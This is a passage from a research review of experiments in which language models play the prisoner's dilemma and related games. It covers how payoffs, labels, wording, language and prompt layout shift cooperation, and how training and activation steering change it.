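An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model that nothing will follow this round, asking which move earns more, and then asking for its move. If the model answers that defection earns more but still cooperates, it is knowingly giving up points. If the reminder makes it defect, it had probably overlooked that this was the last round.

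### Comparing models with people

Affonso cites human cooperation rates of about 37% in single-round games and 10% to 20% in the last round of games with a known end. In de Melo and colleagues' data, however, people facing generous partners cooperated in 171 of 329 last rounds, or 52%. Claude Opus 4.6's 57% is far above Affonso's last-round range but close to de Melo and colleagues' figure, so whether a model cooperates more than people do depends on which experiment the human rate comes from.

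A more informative question is whether models change their behaviour in the same situations as people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) took its human figures from an earlier 100-round experiment with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed, since a new partner can't reward earlier cooperation or punish earlier defection.

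The five small open models tested did not show this drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%. Cooperation by Microsoft's Phi instead rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. Phi's total score with a fixed partner, 177 points, was the second closest of the five to the human average of 212, after Llama's 240, so testing only that condition could have made Phi look fairly human. Each result comes from one 100-round run, and the prompt described the models as human decision-makers with limited ability to calculate.

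Larger models' choices depend much more on their partner. The three newest models in de Melo and colleagues' experiment cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Cooperation was 62% with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those who had a bad one. Facial expressions had no overall effect on these models' choices, although the models used them to predict what the partner would do.

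### What makes models cooperate when they want points

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which arrangements lead models to cooperate when told to maximise their own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers can undercut each other's price.

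In single-round games, all the models except the old GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees the other's recent record.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rules in advance.
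- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Universal defection counts as 0% and universal cooperation as 100%. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
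|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Mediators and contracts work well because they can make cooperation the better choice within a single round. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the standard payoffs, if the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 points and refusing earns at most 1. If the other player refuses and defects, delegating earns 1, the same as defecting, so a player never does worse by delegating.

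A contract can do even more, by making cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. If a player who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator c points, exploitation earns 5 − c instead of 5, and being exploited earns c instead of 0. Any c above 2 is enough. The models had to invent such terms themselves and vote on them, and one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group.

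But contracts did not always divide the gains evenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude earned 56%. Contracts also require an enforcer and transferable payoffs, and two AI agents that meet online may have neither.

### Why cooperation weakens when partners change

Agents achieved 59% of the possible gain when they played repeatedly with a fixed partner, but at most 32% when partners changed and cooperation relied on reputation. In theory, both arrangements can support full cooperation. A player with a fixed partner can punish a defection in the next round, but when partners change, the punishment has to come from strangers who have read the defector's record.

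A short record can mislead those strangers, because a player who defected to punish an exploiter looks the same as one who exploited a cooperator. Adding the records of earlier partners should help distinguish the two, but the models achieved only 23% with the fuller records, although the margins of error overlap widely. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, may have hurt more than it helped.

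The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. A good reputation therefore brought no reward, so the models had little reason to build one. Cooperation under the reputation arrangements also rose when another round became less likely, even though this weakens the incentive to cooperate. With a fixed partner, the probability of another round made little difference within the tested range of 70% to 90%.

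### What selection for payoff does

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and applied the replicator equation for 1,000 steps. In the single-round games, the models that cooperated more, such as GPT-4o, died out, and cooperation, already rare, almost disappeared. In the repeated games, defectors earned less because their partners retaliated. Models that cooperated with each other took over, and the average gain rose from 59% to 99%. The researchers could not run the simulation for the reputation arrangements because each game mixed many partners.

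These results support the idea that competition between models need not destroy cooperation if the models meet repeatedly, but they don't show that the cooperation would last. The simulation changed only the shares of six existing models and added no new strategies, so it could not produce the cycles of invasion that García and van Veelen expect. Its payoffs also came from only three games for each combination of players.

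### When the partner is similar

Models may also cooperate in a single round if they believe that the other player thinks as they do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to their partner. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, and went back to always defecting at higher scores.

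Many of the models treated the score as the probability b that the partner would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the standard payoffs, cooperating then earns 3b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when b is above 1/3. If the partner would otherwise make the opposite choice, defecting earns b + 5(1 − b) on average, and cooperation is better only when b is above 5/7. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason instead that its choice could not influence the partner's, which makes defection better at any score. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right, so defecting against a near-copy isn't necessarily a mistake. A model may also cooperate with copies of itself because it expects them to make the same choice, which it wouldn't expect of other partners.

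### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, as evidence that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' trust game, in which Llama 3.3 70B cooperated far less when it reasoned in writing.

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. Affonso's data include two such pairs, and cooperation barely changed in either. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected in single-round games whether or not it could reason first. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that defection in such games isn't confined to reasoning models. They speculate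 that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models.

De Melo and colleagues compared two generations of models. Among the older, non-reasoning models, average cooperation ranged from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 56.8% for Claude 3.5. The newer reasoning models all averaged between 52.3% and 56.7%, so they cooperated no less overall. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the generations also differ in size and training. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in a separate set of games.

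The same experiment included the harmony game, in which each player earns 8 points if both cooperate, 7 if only one does and 3 if neither does, so cooperating is always better. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match an uncooperative partner. The newer models always cooperated, and with their reasoning effort set to the minimum they failed to do so only once. This suggests that most of the improvement came from training rather than from thinking longer about each move.

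Newer models therefore seem to follow the payoffs more consistently, which can raise or lower cooperation. They cooperate in the harmony game and defect in single-round dilemmas when their goal is to score points. GPT-5.2 does both within one game, cooperating with a generous partner until the final round and then defecting. Liu and colleagues' result shows that reasoning can still reduce cooperation in particular settings, but the evidence doesn't show that it does so in general.

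### Models that remain untested

Published tests lag behind the models that people use. The newest models tested so far are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Ufeoshi and colleagues asked them for only one further move in each trial. Kundu and colleagues tested recent models from xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, mainly in single-round games. As of early December 2026, no published results could be found for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

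Results for earlier models are a poor substitute for testing newer ones, because behaviour can change a lot even between close versions. In Affonso's games, GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%.

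## What wording, language and payoff size do to the choice

Language models learn from text that includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model that cooperates may be responding to the payoffs, or repeating the answer that usually goes with a familiar game. Researchers can tell these apart by changing either the payoffs or the wording while keeping the other fixed.

### Swapping the payoffs of the two moves

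Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, for a first move in a repeated game. In the standard version, each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. A player who defects alone goes free while the other serves five years. The flipped version swapped the two labels, so choosing "defect" had the consequences of cooperating, and vice versa. A model that follows the payoffs should therefore choose the opposite label in the flipped version.

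Ong wrote three versions of the prompt. One named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Another left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The most neutral one described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars. The table shows how often each model chose the move that was cooperative according to the payoffs, whatever its label. Each figure is a percentage of 20 runs.

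| Prompt | Payoffs | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answer only | Mistral, reasoning first | Mistral, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | Standard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Named game | Flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No name, same words | Standard | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| No name, same words | Flipped | 35 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
| X and Y | Standard | 95 | 75 | 89 | 100 |
| X and Y | Flipped | 100 | 70 | 75 | 90 |

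In the named game, both models chose "cooperate" every time, even when the payoffs made that the selfish move. In the reasoning that Ong quotes, both models recalled that Tit for Tat starts by cooperating and did not adjust to the new payoffs. When the moves were labelled X and Y, they usually picked whichever letter was better for both players. The models could therefore use the payoffs, but the familiar words in the named game led them not to.

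Reasoning helped GPT-4o with the neutral prompt but may have hurt it with the familiar words. When the payoffs were flipped and the game had no name, GPT-4o picked the cooperative move in 14 of 20 runs without reasoning and 7 of 20 with it, though 20 runs are too few to be sure of that difference. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma and then misstated some of the payoffs as the usual ones.

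### Removing the wording in steps

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the wording more gradually. They had two copies of a model play 50 rounds with the standard payoffs, answering each round with one word. Their full prompt named the game, told the model to act rationally and maximise its own total payoff, and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The table shows the first player's cooperation rate, in percent, as they changed the prompt.

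| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Game presented as a neutral task | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, payoffs of 11, 7, 3 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| "Circle" and "Square" as the moves | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models cooperated in nearly every round when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Removing the name of the game or changing the payoffs made little difference. When the moves were called "Circle" and "Square" instead, the models' cooperation fell to about half or less.

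Wording also affected Llama-3-8B's choices, but in the opposite direction. It almost always defected in the named game and cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. A researcher who saw only the named game would have concluded that this model, unlike the larger ones, follows its incentives.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the larger models' cooperation as a failure to play the Nash equilibrium. That is true of a single round, but their prompt mentions "many rounds" and gives no end, and mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium in an open-ended game. New labels changed how these models played, which is better evidence that they weren't following the payoffs.

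The pattern also depended on the models answering without reasoning first. When they reasoned step by step before moving in the named game, Llama-3-70B defected almost throughout, and the two Qwen models cooperated in roughly 15% to 22% of rounds. This doesn't prove they had worked out the incentives, because the prompt still stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested removing that statement only when the models gave one-word answers.

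### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether models are still good at strategy when the prompt contains no hint of a famous game. They generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs, called the moves Circle and Square, and measured how close each pair's play over 50 rounds came to an equilibrium of the single-round game.

Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. The successes were mostly in the easiest games, where each player has one move that is always better. In twelve of the games, the only equilibrium requires both players to choose at random with certain probabilities, and no model came close to it.

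Six of the 48 games were social dilemmas, in which the equilibrium leaves both players worse off than another outcome would. The three larger models had always cooperated in the named game, but in these six they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Llama-3-8B cooperated 2% of the time in the named game but 95% of the time in one of the six, although the payoffs in those two games have the same order.

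The random dilemmas aren't exact substitutes for the standard game, because the two players have different payoffs and, in two of the six games, the condition 2R > T + S fails for one player. In one of these games, that player earns 2 points a round from steady cooperation but would average 4 if the two players took turns exploiting each other, so low cooperation there may be sensible. The Circle and Square version of the standard game is a cleaner test of the labels' effect.

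### What happens inside the models

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next word. The logit lens technique applies this conversion after every layer to show roughly what the model would answer if it skipped the remaining layers.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the lens to Llama-3-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. Their prompts contained constructed histories in which both players had always defected. Up to layer 23, defection had the higher probability. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the last layer. The larger models showed a similar late rise but a smaller final drop, from a peak of 0.970 to 0.821 at the output in Llama-3-70B and from 0.970 to 0.589 in Qwen2.5-72B.

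When the actions were labelled Circle and Square, the late rise in the probability of cooperating disappeared. In Llama-3-8B, the probability peaked as early as layer 8 and then fell to 0.150. The late rise was even stronger in the original version of Llama-3-8B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and the last layer of that version did not reverse it. The pull towards cooperation therefore probably comes from the model's initial training text rather than from later training to be helpful.

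The link between these readings and actual play is weaker than Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest. They report that the final readings rank the three models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning. They get this ranking by counting Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative, but its score of 0.00 on their own measure means it defected. The final readings fit the one-word answers better, because the only model with a reading below one half is also the only one that defected in those answers.

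Even then, the readings don't explain why Llama-3-8B's play changed. Its final reading stayed between 0.359 and 0.393 in all four prompts that used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", while its cooperation in games ranged from 2% to 100%. One reason may be that the lens prompts always showed mutual defection, whereas the histories in the games depended on how the model had played.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the model's choice by altering its internal activity. They averaged the difference in its layer 22 activity between contrasting prompts, which gave them a single direction, or pattern of activity. They then set the strength of this pattern to each of twenty values between −30 and +30 just before the model answered. The probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model still wrote fluent text.

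This is good evidence that the pattern influences the choice, but the method that found it doesn't reliably find it again. Repeating the extraction on three new sets of prompts gave a different direction each time, almost at right angles to the original. Adjusting the strength of the new direction never raised the probability of cooperating above 0.51. Other researchers have altered models' internal activity to change cooperation, as the next section describes.

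### Why other neutral prompts still produce cooperation

The larger models stopped cooperating steadily when the options were called Circle and Square, but other models cooperate readily without the familiar words. The five models that Pal and colleagues tested chose between L and R, and they always cooperated again after a round of mutual cooperation. In Ong's test, where the options were X and Y, the two models picked the cooperative letter in 70% to 100% of first rounds.

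The age of the models explains little of this. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, but so do GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo. The same model can also give both results. With neutral labels, Llama 3.3 70B gave one result in Pal and colleagues' experiment and the other in Affonso's.

The stated goal is a more likely cause. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told the models to maximise their own total payoff. When Pal and colleagues added a similar sentence to their neutral prompt, three of their five models switched to Always Defect. Ong's neutral prompt contained no such instruction. The larger Llama and Qwen models cooperated despite the instruction when one of the moves was called "Cooperate", so the familiar word may have influenced them more than the goal did.

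The history probably matters as well. Ong recorded only the first move, and Pal and colleagues showed one earlier round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos included every past round in the prompt, up to 49. Their readings of the model's internals suggest that with neutral labels, Llama-3-8B largely repeats whatever moves it sees. After a history in which both players had always made the same move, it gave that move a probability of 0.85 to 0.93. An early defection that happened by chance could therefore set the pattern for the rest of the game.

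The results at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, support this explanation. At that setting, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round with Circle and Square, but with some randomness in their answers, they averaged 72% and 47% cooperation. Four of Pal and colleagues' five models also ran at temperature zero, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from this setting.

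Neutral labels remove a word that kept some models cooperating whatever else happened, so the goal, the history and chance have more influence on the choice. Models can still cooperate under neutral labels. Researchers could measure each influence by running the Circle and Square game with and without the instruction to maximise payoff, and by reporting the first round separately.

### Multiplying every payoff

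A player that cares only about its points should make the same choice when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, such as when 3 and 5 points become 3,000 and 5,000. Han and colleagues tested whether language models do this.

The researchers had copies of five models play 10,000 ten-round games. They assembled the data in August and September 2026. The prompt told a story about a criminal interrogation and listed penalties to minimise. At the base scale, each player received 2 penalty points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. A lone defector received 0 and the other player received 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves at six of the scales.

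| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 38 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 54 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 69 | 77 | 75 | 73 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 49 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 44 | 81 | 88 | 65 | 87 |
| Average | 48 | 51 | 61 | 62 | 57 | 60 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the payoff scale by more than chance would explain, but the rates moved in different directions. Grok's changed most, rising in English from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest. Grok accounts for almost all of the rise in the average. The other four models average 53% at the smallest scale and 54% at the largest.

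A fixed preference for cooperating wouldn't explain Grok's behaviour, because larger penalties would make points count for more against that preference, and the model should then cooperate less. The way models read numbers is a more plausible explanation, since the largest changes occurred when the penalties were small fractions. The number of decimal places alone doesn't seem to be responsible. When Han and colleagues wrote the same penalties for Gemini with three decimals instead of two, its cooperation changed by about one percentage point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten.

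The payoff scale affected cooperation even in the first round, when the models had no history to react to. Grok's first-round cooperation rate varied by 76 percentage points across the ten scales, and Gemini's by 37.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that changing the payoffs had little effect on their larger models, but they only doubled each payoff and added 1. Han and colleagues varied the payoffs over a range of 100,000 to 1. Their models also chose between Options A and B, without a word like "Cooperate" to keep their choices stable.

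### Why rescaling can still change selection

An equilibrium depends only on which of two payoffs is larger, and rescaling doesn't change that. Under the Fermi rule, selection also depends on the size of the difference, so scaling the payoffs up has the same effect as raising β.

Suppose that one unconditional cooperator lives among defectors. It receives 10 penalty points a round and each defector receives about 6, a difference of 4. With a selection strength β of 0.1 and a scale λ, the cooperator switches to defection when it compares itself with a defector with probability

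p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 4λ)).

This is 50.1% at a scale of 0.01, 60% at 1 and 98% at 10. The best reply is the same at all three scales, and only the strength of selection changes.

Han and colleagues used this rule to calculate what would happen in a population of 100 players who could use Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, with a 5% chance of error on each move. They compared the long-run share of players using Always Defect with the share of the models' games that most resembled that strategy.

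| Always Defect, in percent | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 27 | 38 | 61 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Games played by the models | 44 | 40 | 28 | 27 | 31 | 28 |

In the simulated population, larger payoffs helped defectors in all 80 combinations of population size, selection strength and noise that the researchers tried. The language models, taken together, defected less as payoffs grew.

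This doesn't contradict the evolutionary theory, because the models weren't copying one another's strategies. But it matters to anyone who measures how a model plays and then uses the results to simulate a population. Changing the payoff scale may alter both the model's behaviour and the strength of selection, and the two changes can work in opposite directions.

### Prompt language and a one-line persona

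Han and colleagues ran every game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Differences between models accounted for 45% of the variation in cooperation, and differences between languages for only 1.5%. But a further 17% came from particular combinations of model and language. Languages had little effect on average because each affected the models differently.

Language strongly affected how often some models cooperated. At the base scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated 86% of the time in English but 50% in Vietnamese, while Grok's rate rose from 88% in English to 99% in Vietnamese. GPT's 36-point difference was nearly as large as the 46-point gap between the most and least cooperative of the five models in English, whose rates ranged from 42% to 88%. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study with three older models, also concluded that language sometimes mattered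 as much as the model.

Not all of these differences are due to language. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the players to maximise their reward, an error that Han and colleagues inherited from existing templates and kept. A model that followed the instruction literally would have tried to collect penalties. Comparisons among the other three languages are more reliable.

Each prompt also included one line about the model's character, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time with the "cooperative" line and 80% with the "selfish" one.

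Han and colleagues think the interrogation story may have caused the reversal. A "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the police, which is defection in the prisoner's dilemma. This would explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why Claude and Gemini reversed only when the penalties were tiny. The two personas were equally common, so the rates in the tables are averages over conflicting instructions, not any model's natural rate of cooperation.

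### Changing only the layout of an instruction

Ye, Cao and colleagues ran two audits of how much such choices matter. The newer one, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), used ten-round games with the standard payoffs and 30 runs for each version of the prompt. Every version described the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, in either a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table of properties.

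When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The researchers also varied how the prompt presented past rounds and whether it described the game in the language of ordinary game theory, morality or risk. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
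|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the player's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Moral language tended to raise cooperation, which makes sense because it gives the player another reason to cooperate. The effect of layout is harder to justify. In their earlier audit, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more against Always Cooperate when the prompt used a table than when it used a paragraph. Always defecting against this opponent earns 2 points a round more than always cooperating, so the model must have switched from virtually always cooperating with the paragraph to virtually always defecting with the table.

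Changing the paragraph to a list usually had a larger effect when a model played against a copy of itself. The change shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy and by an average of 27 points against four fixed opponents. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, probably because two copies that become more willing to defect provoke each other. For DeepSeek it was 9 points smaller. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers can't predict how sensitive a simulation will be from tests of a single agent or of another model.

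### What a sound set of prompts varies and reports

A sound test includes prompt changes that should affect the choice, such as a higher stopping probability or a different goal, and changes that shouldn't, such as new names for the moves. If a model reacts to the names as strongly as to the stopping probability, we can learn little from its cooperation rate about how it responds to incentives.

Ong's swap is the most informative variation because the familiar word suggests one move while the payoffs favour the other. The set should also include neutral labels and reverse the order of the moves in the prompt, since the pattern inside Llama-3-8B depended on which label came first in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's random games. Payoffs should appear at several scales, including fractions if the agent will deal with them in use. The instruction to maximise points should appear in only some prompts,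 since it can turn a cooperator into a defector.

Two sets of labels, two orders, two assignments of payoffs, three scales and two goals make 48 prompts. Collecting 50 answers to each prompt for the opening round and for each of the four states gives 12,000 answers per model. The cost is modest for small models; Han and colleagues collected 240,000 decisions from six models for less than $160. Testing layouts, languages, longer histories and written reasoning in every combination would multiply the number of prompts, so researchers may have to vary those one at a time.

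A published result should include the exact prompts, the dated version of the model, the temperature and the number of past rounds shown. It should also explain how unclear answers were handled. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice, then counted an answer that was still unclear as a defection, which can only lower the cooperation rate. Readers also need to know whether the numbers in the prompt are gains or losses, and whether the model could identify which move was better for both players.

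Studies should report results for each prompt and model separately, because an average can hide large effects. In Han and colleagues' data, the average across models varied by 15 percentage points over the ten scales, while Grok's result varied by 64.

Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers write down their claim before testing, decide which changes it should hold under, and then report whether it did. For example, the claim that a model retaliates after being exploited could hold for every label, layout and payoff scale, even if the exact rate varies. A more specific claim, such as "this model cooperates 98% of the time", would have failed for GPT-5.2 when a paragraph was changed to a list.

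## Changing a model's cooperation, and whether the change carries over

Rewording a prompt can change a model's choices without changing the model. Researchers can also change the model itself, either by training it further or by altering its internal activity while it runs. The change is most useful if it carries over to other situations, because few deployed agents will face a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs written out.

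### Training with the game as the environment

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's answers a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (ICLR 2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to produce the rewards. They trained Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt gave the payoffs and the result of the last round, and asked which action would score the most points, with cooperation labelled "action1" and defection "action2". In the main runs the opponent played Tit for Tat.

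The researchers compared four rewards. The first was the model's own points. The norm reward was −3 if the model defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The joint reward was the sum of both players' points. The combined reward was the model's own points minus any norm penalty. The table shows how much reward the model gains or loses by defecting instead of cooperating.

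| Last round | Own points | Norm | Joint payoff | Own points and norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| CD | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| DC | +1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| DD | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 |

The norm reward depends on the state, because the opponent cooperated only in CC and DC. Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Forgiver all keep the norm. Grim and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift break it, since both defect after DC. The joint reward favours cooperation in every state, so it trains an unconditional cooperator. The combined reward favours cooperating after CC and DC and defecting after CD and DD, which is Tit for Tat.

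The model learned to defect when its reward was its own points. Tennant and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium against Tit for Tat, but it is a poor strategy in a long game because it scores 1 point a round, while cooperation would score 3. The reward for each move counted only that round's points, which probably explains why the model never learned to protect its points in later rounds.

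With the norm reward, the model almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators. It also began cooperating in general, although the reward was the same for either move after an opponent defected. With the joint reward, it settled into mutual cooperation. The researchers also trained some models on their own points for 500 updates and then on a moral reward for another 500. In later tests, these models played much like models trained only on the moral reward.

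### From one matrix game to four others

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-move games, using the new labels "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that moved at random. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is risky. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to match but prefer different options. In Defective Coordination, the players must defect to get the highest joint payoff.

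The norm carried over well. In all five games, the model trained on it hardly ever defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one who had just defected. The model trained on joint payoff cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in Defective Coordination, where cooperating lowered the joint payoff. It had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise joint payoff, and its training didn't distinguish the two because cooperating always maximises joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

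The test of the norm was easier to pass, since a model can follow the norm without looking at the payoffs, by choosing the cooperative option whenever the opponent last chose it. Cooperation was also the lower-numbered option in both pairs of labels, so the model may have learned a pattern of choosing options instead of a moral rule. Two other results support this possibility. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the model's behaviour changed, and they concluded that it could not reason about the labels in reverse. When they used those labels in unrelated prompts with no payoffs, the trained models often kept to their pattern from the game.

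Training on several games with randomly swapped labels would make such habits useless. Including games like Defective Coordination would also separate the goal of a high joint payoff from the habit of cooperating.

### Rational and moral agents

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made two versions of GPT-4o by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Each version learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The rational version learned to maximise its own expected points. The moral version learned to weigh equally its own expected points and the points it would earn if the other player used the same strategy. The latter is a form of Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

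One of their examples has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. It assumes that 28% of second players return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection, as people did in an earlier experiment. The first player then expects

cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7.

A rational agent therefore cooperates when it moves first. When it moves second, it always defects, because defecting gets it more whether the first player cooperated (90 rather than 81) or defected (38 rather than 34). A moral agent moving second cooperates if the first player did. Two players who do this get 81 each, while two who use the rational strategy average 62.

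The table gives the percentage who cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| Original GPT-4o | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Rational version | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral version | 98 | 89 | 6 |

The moral version and the original are hard to tell apart on these averages. They differ most when T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, where the original returned cooperation 90% of the time and the moral version 32%. These payoffs break the usual condition 2R > T + S, so the moral calculation no longer favours returning cooperation. Training apparently made the model's cooperation more sensitive to the payoffs, though the evidence comes mainly from one of the six payoff sets.

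The rational version didn't fully learn its own rule. It cooperated every time it moved first, even in the game just described, where its reported beliefs imply that cooperating would earn about 27 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that it picked up this habit from the training examples, many of which they had chosen because cooperating first was the best move. The training also carried over only partly to the trust game, a closely related game in which the rational version returned money 55% of the time, although keeping it paid more.

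It also affected decisions much less like the prisoner's dilemma. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both versions approved of saving the larger number of people. The rational version became less willing to buy such a car if its own family would be at risk, while the moral version's answers did not depend on who was in the car. The researchers also had the models set prices, and the results matter for the objection at the end of this section.

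### Steering a model while it runs

Steering leaves the trained model as it is and changes its internal activity during use, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did with their cooperation direction in Llama-3-8B. The usual method adds a direction, or fixed pattern of activity, at a chosen layer:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction.

A positive strength pushes the model towards what the direction represents, and a negative strength pushes it away. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, took directions from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to break a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept.

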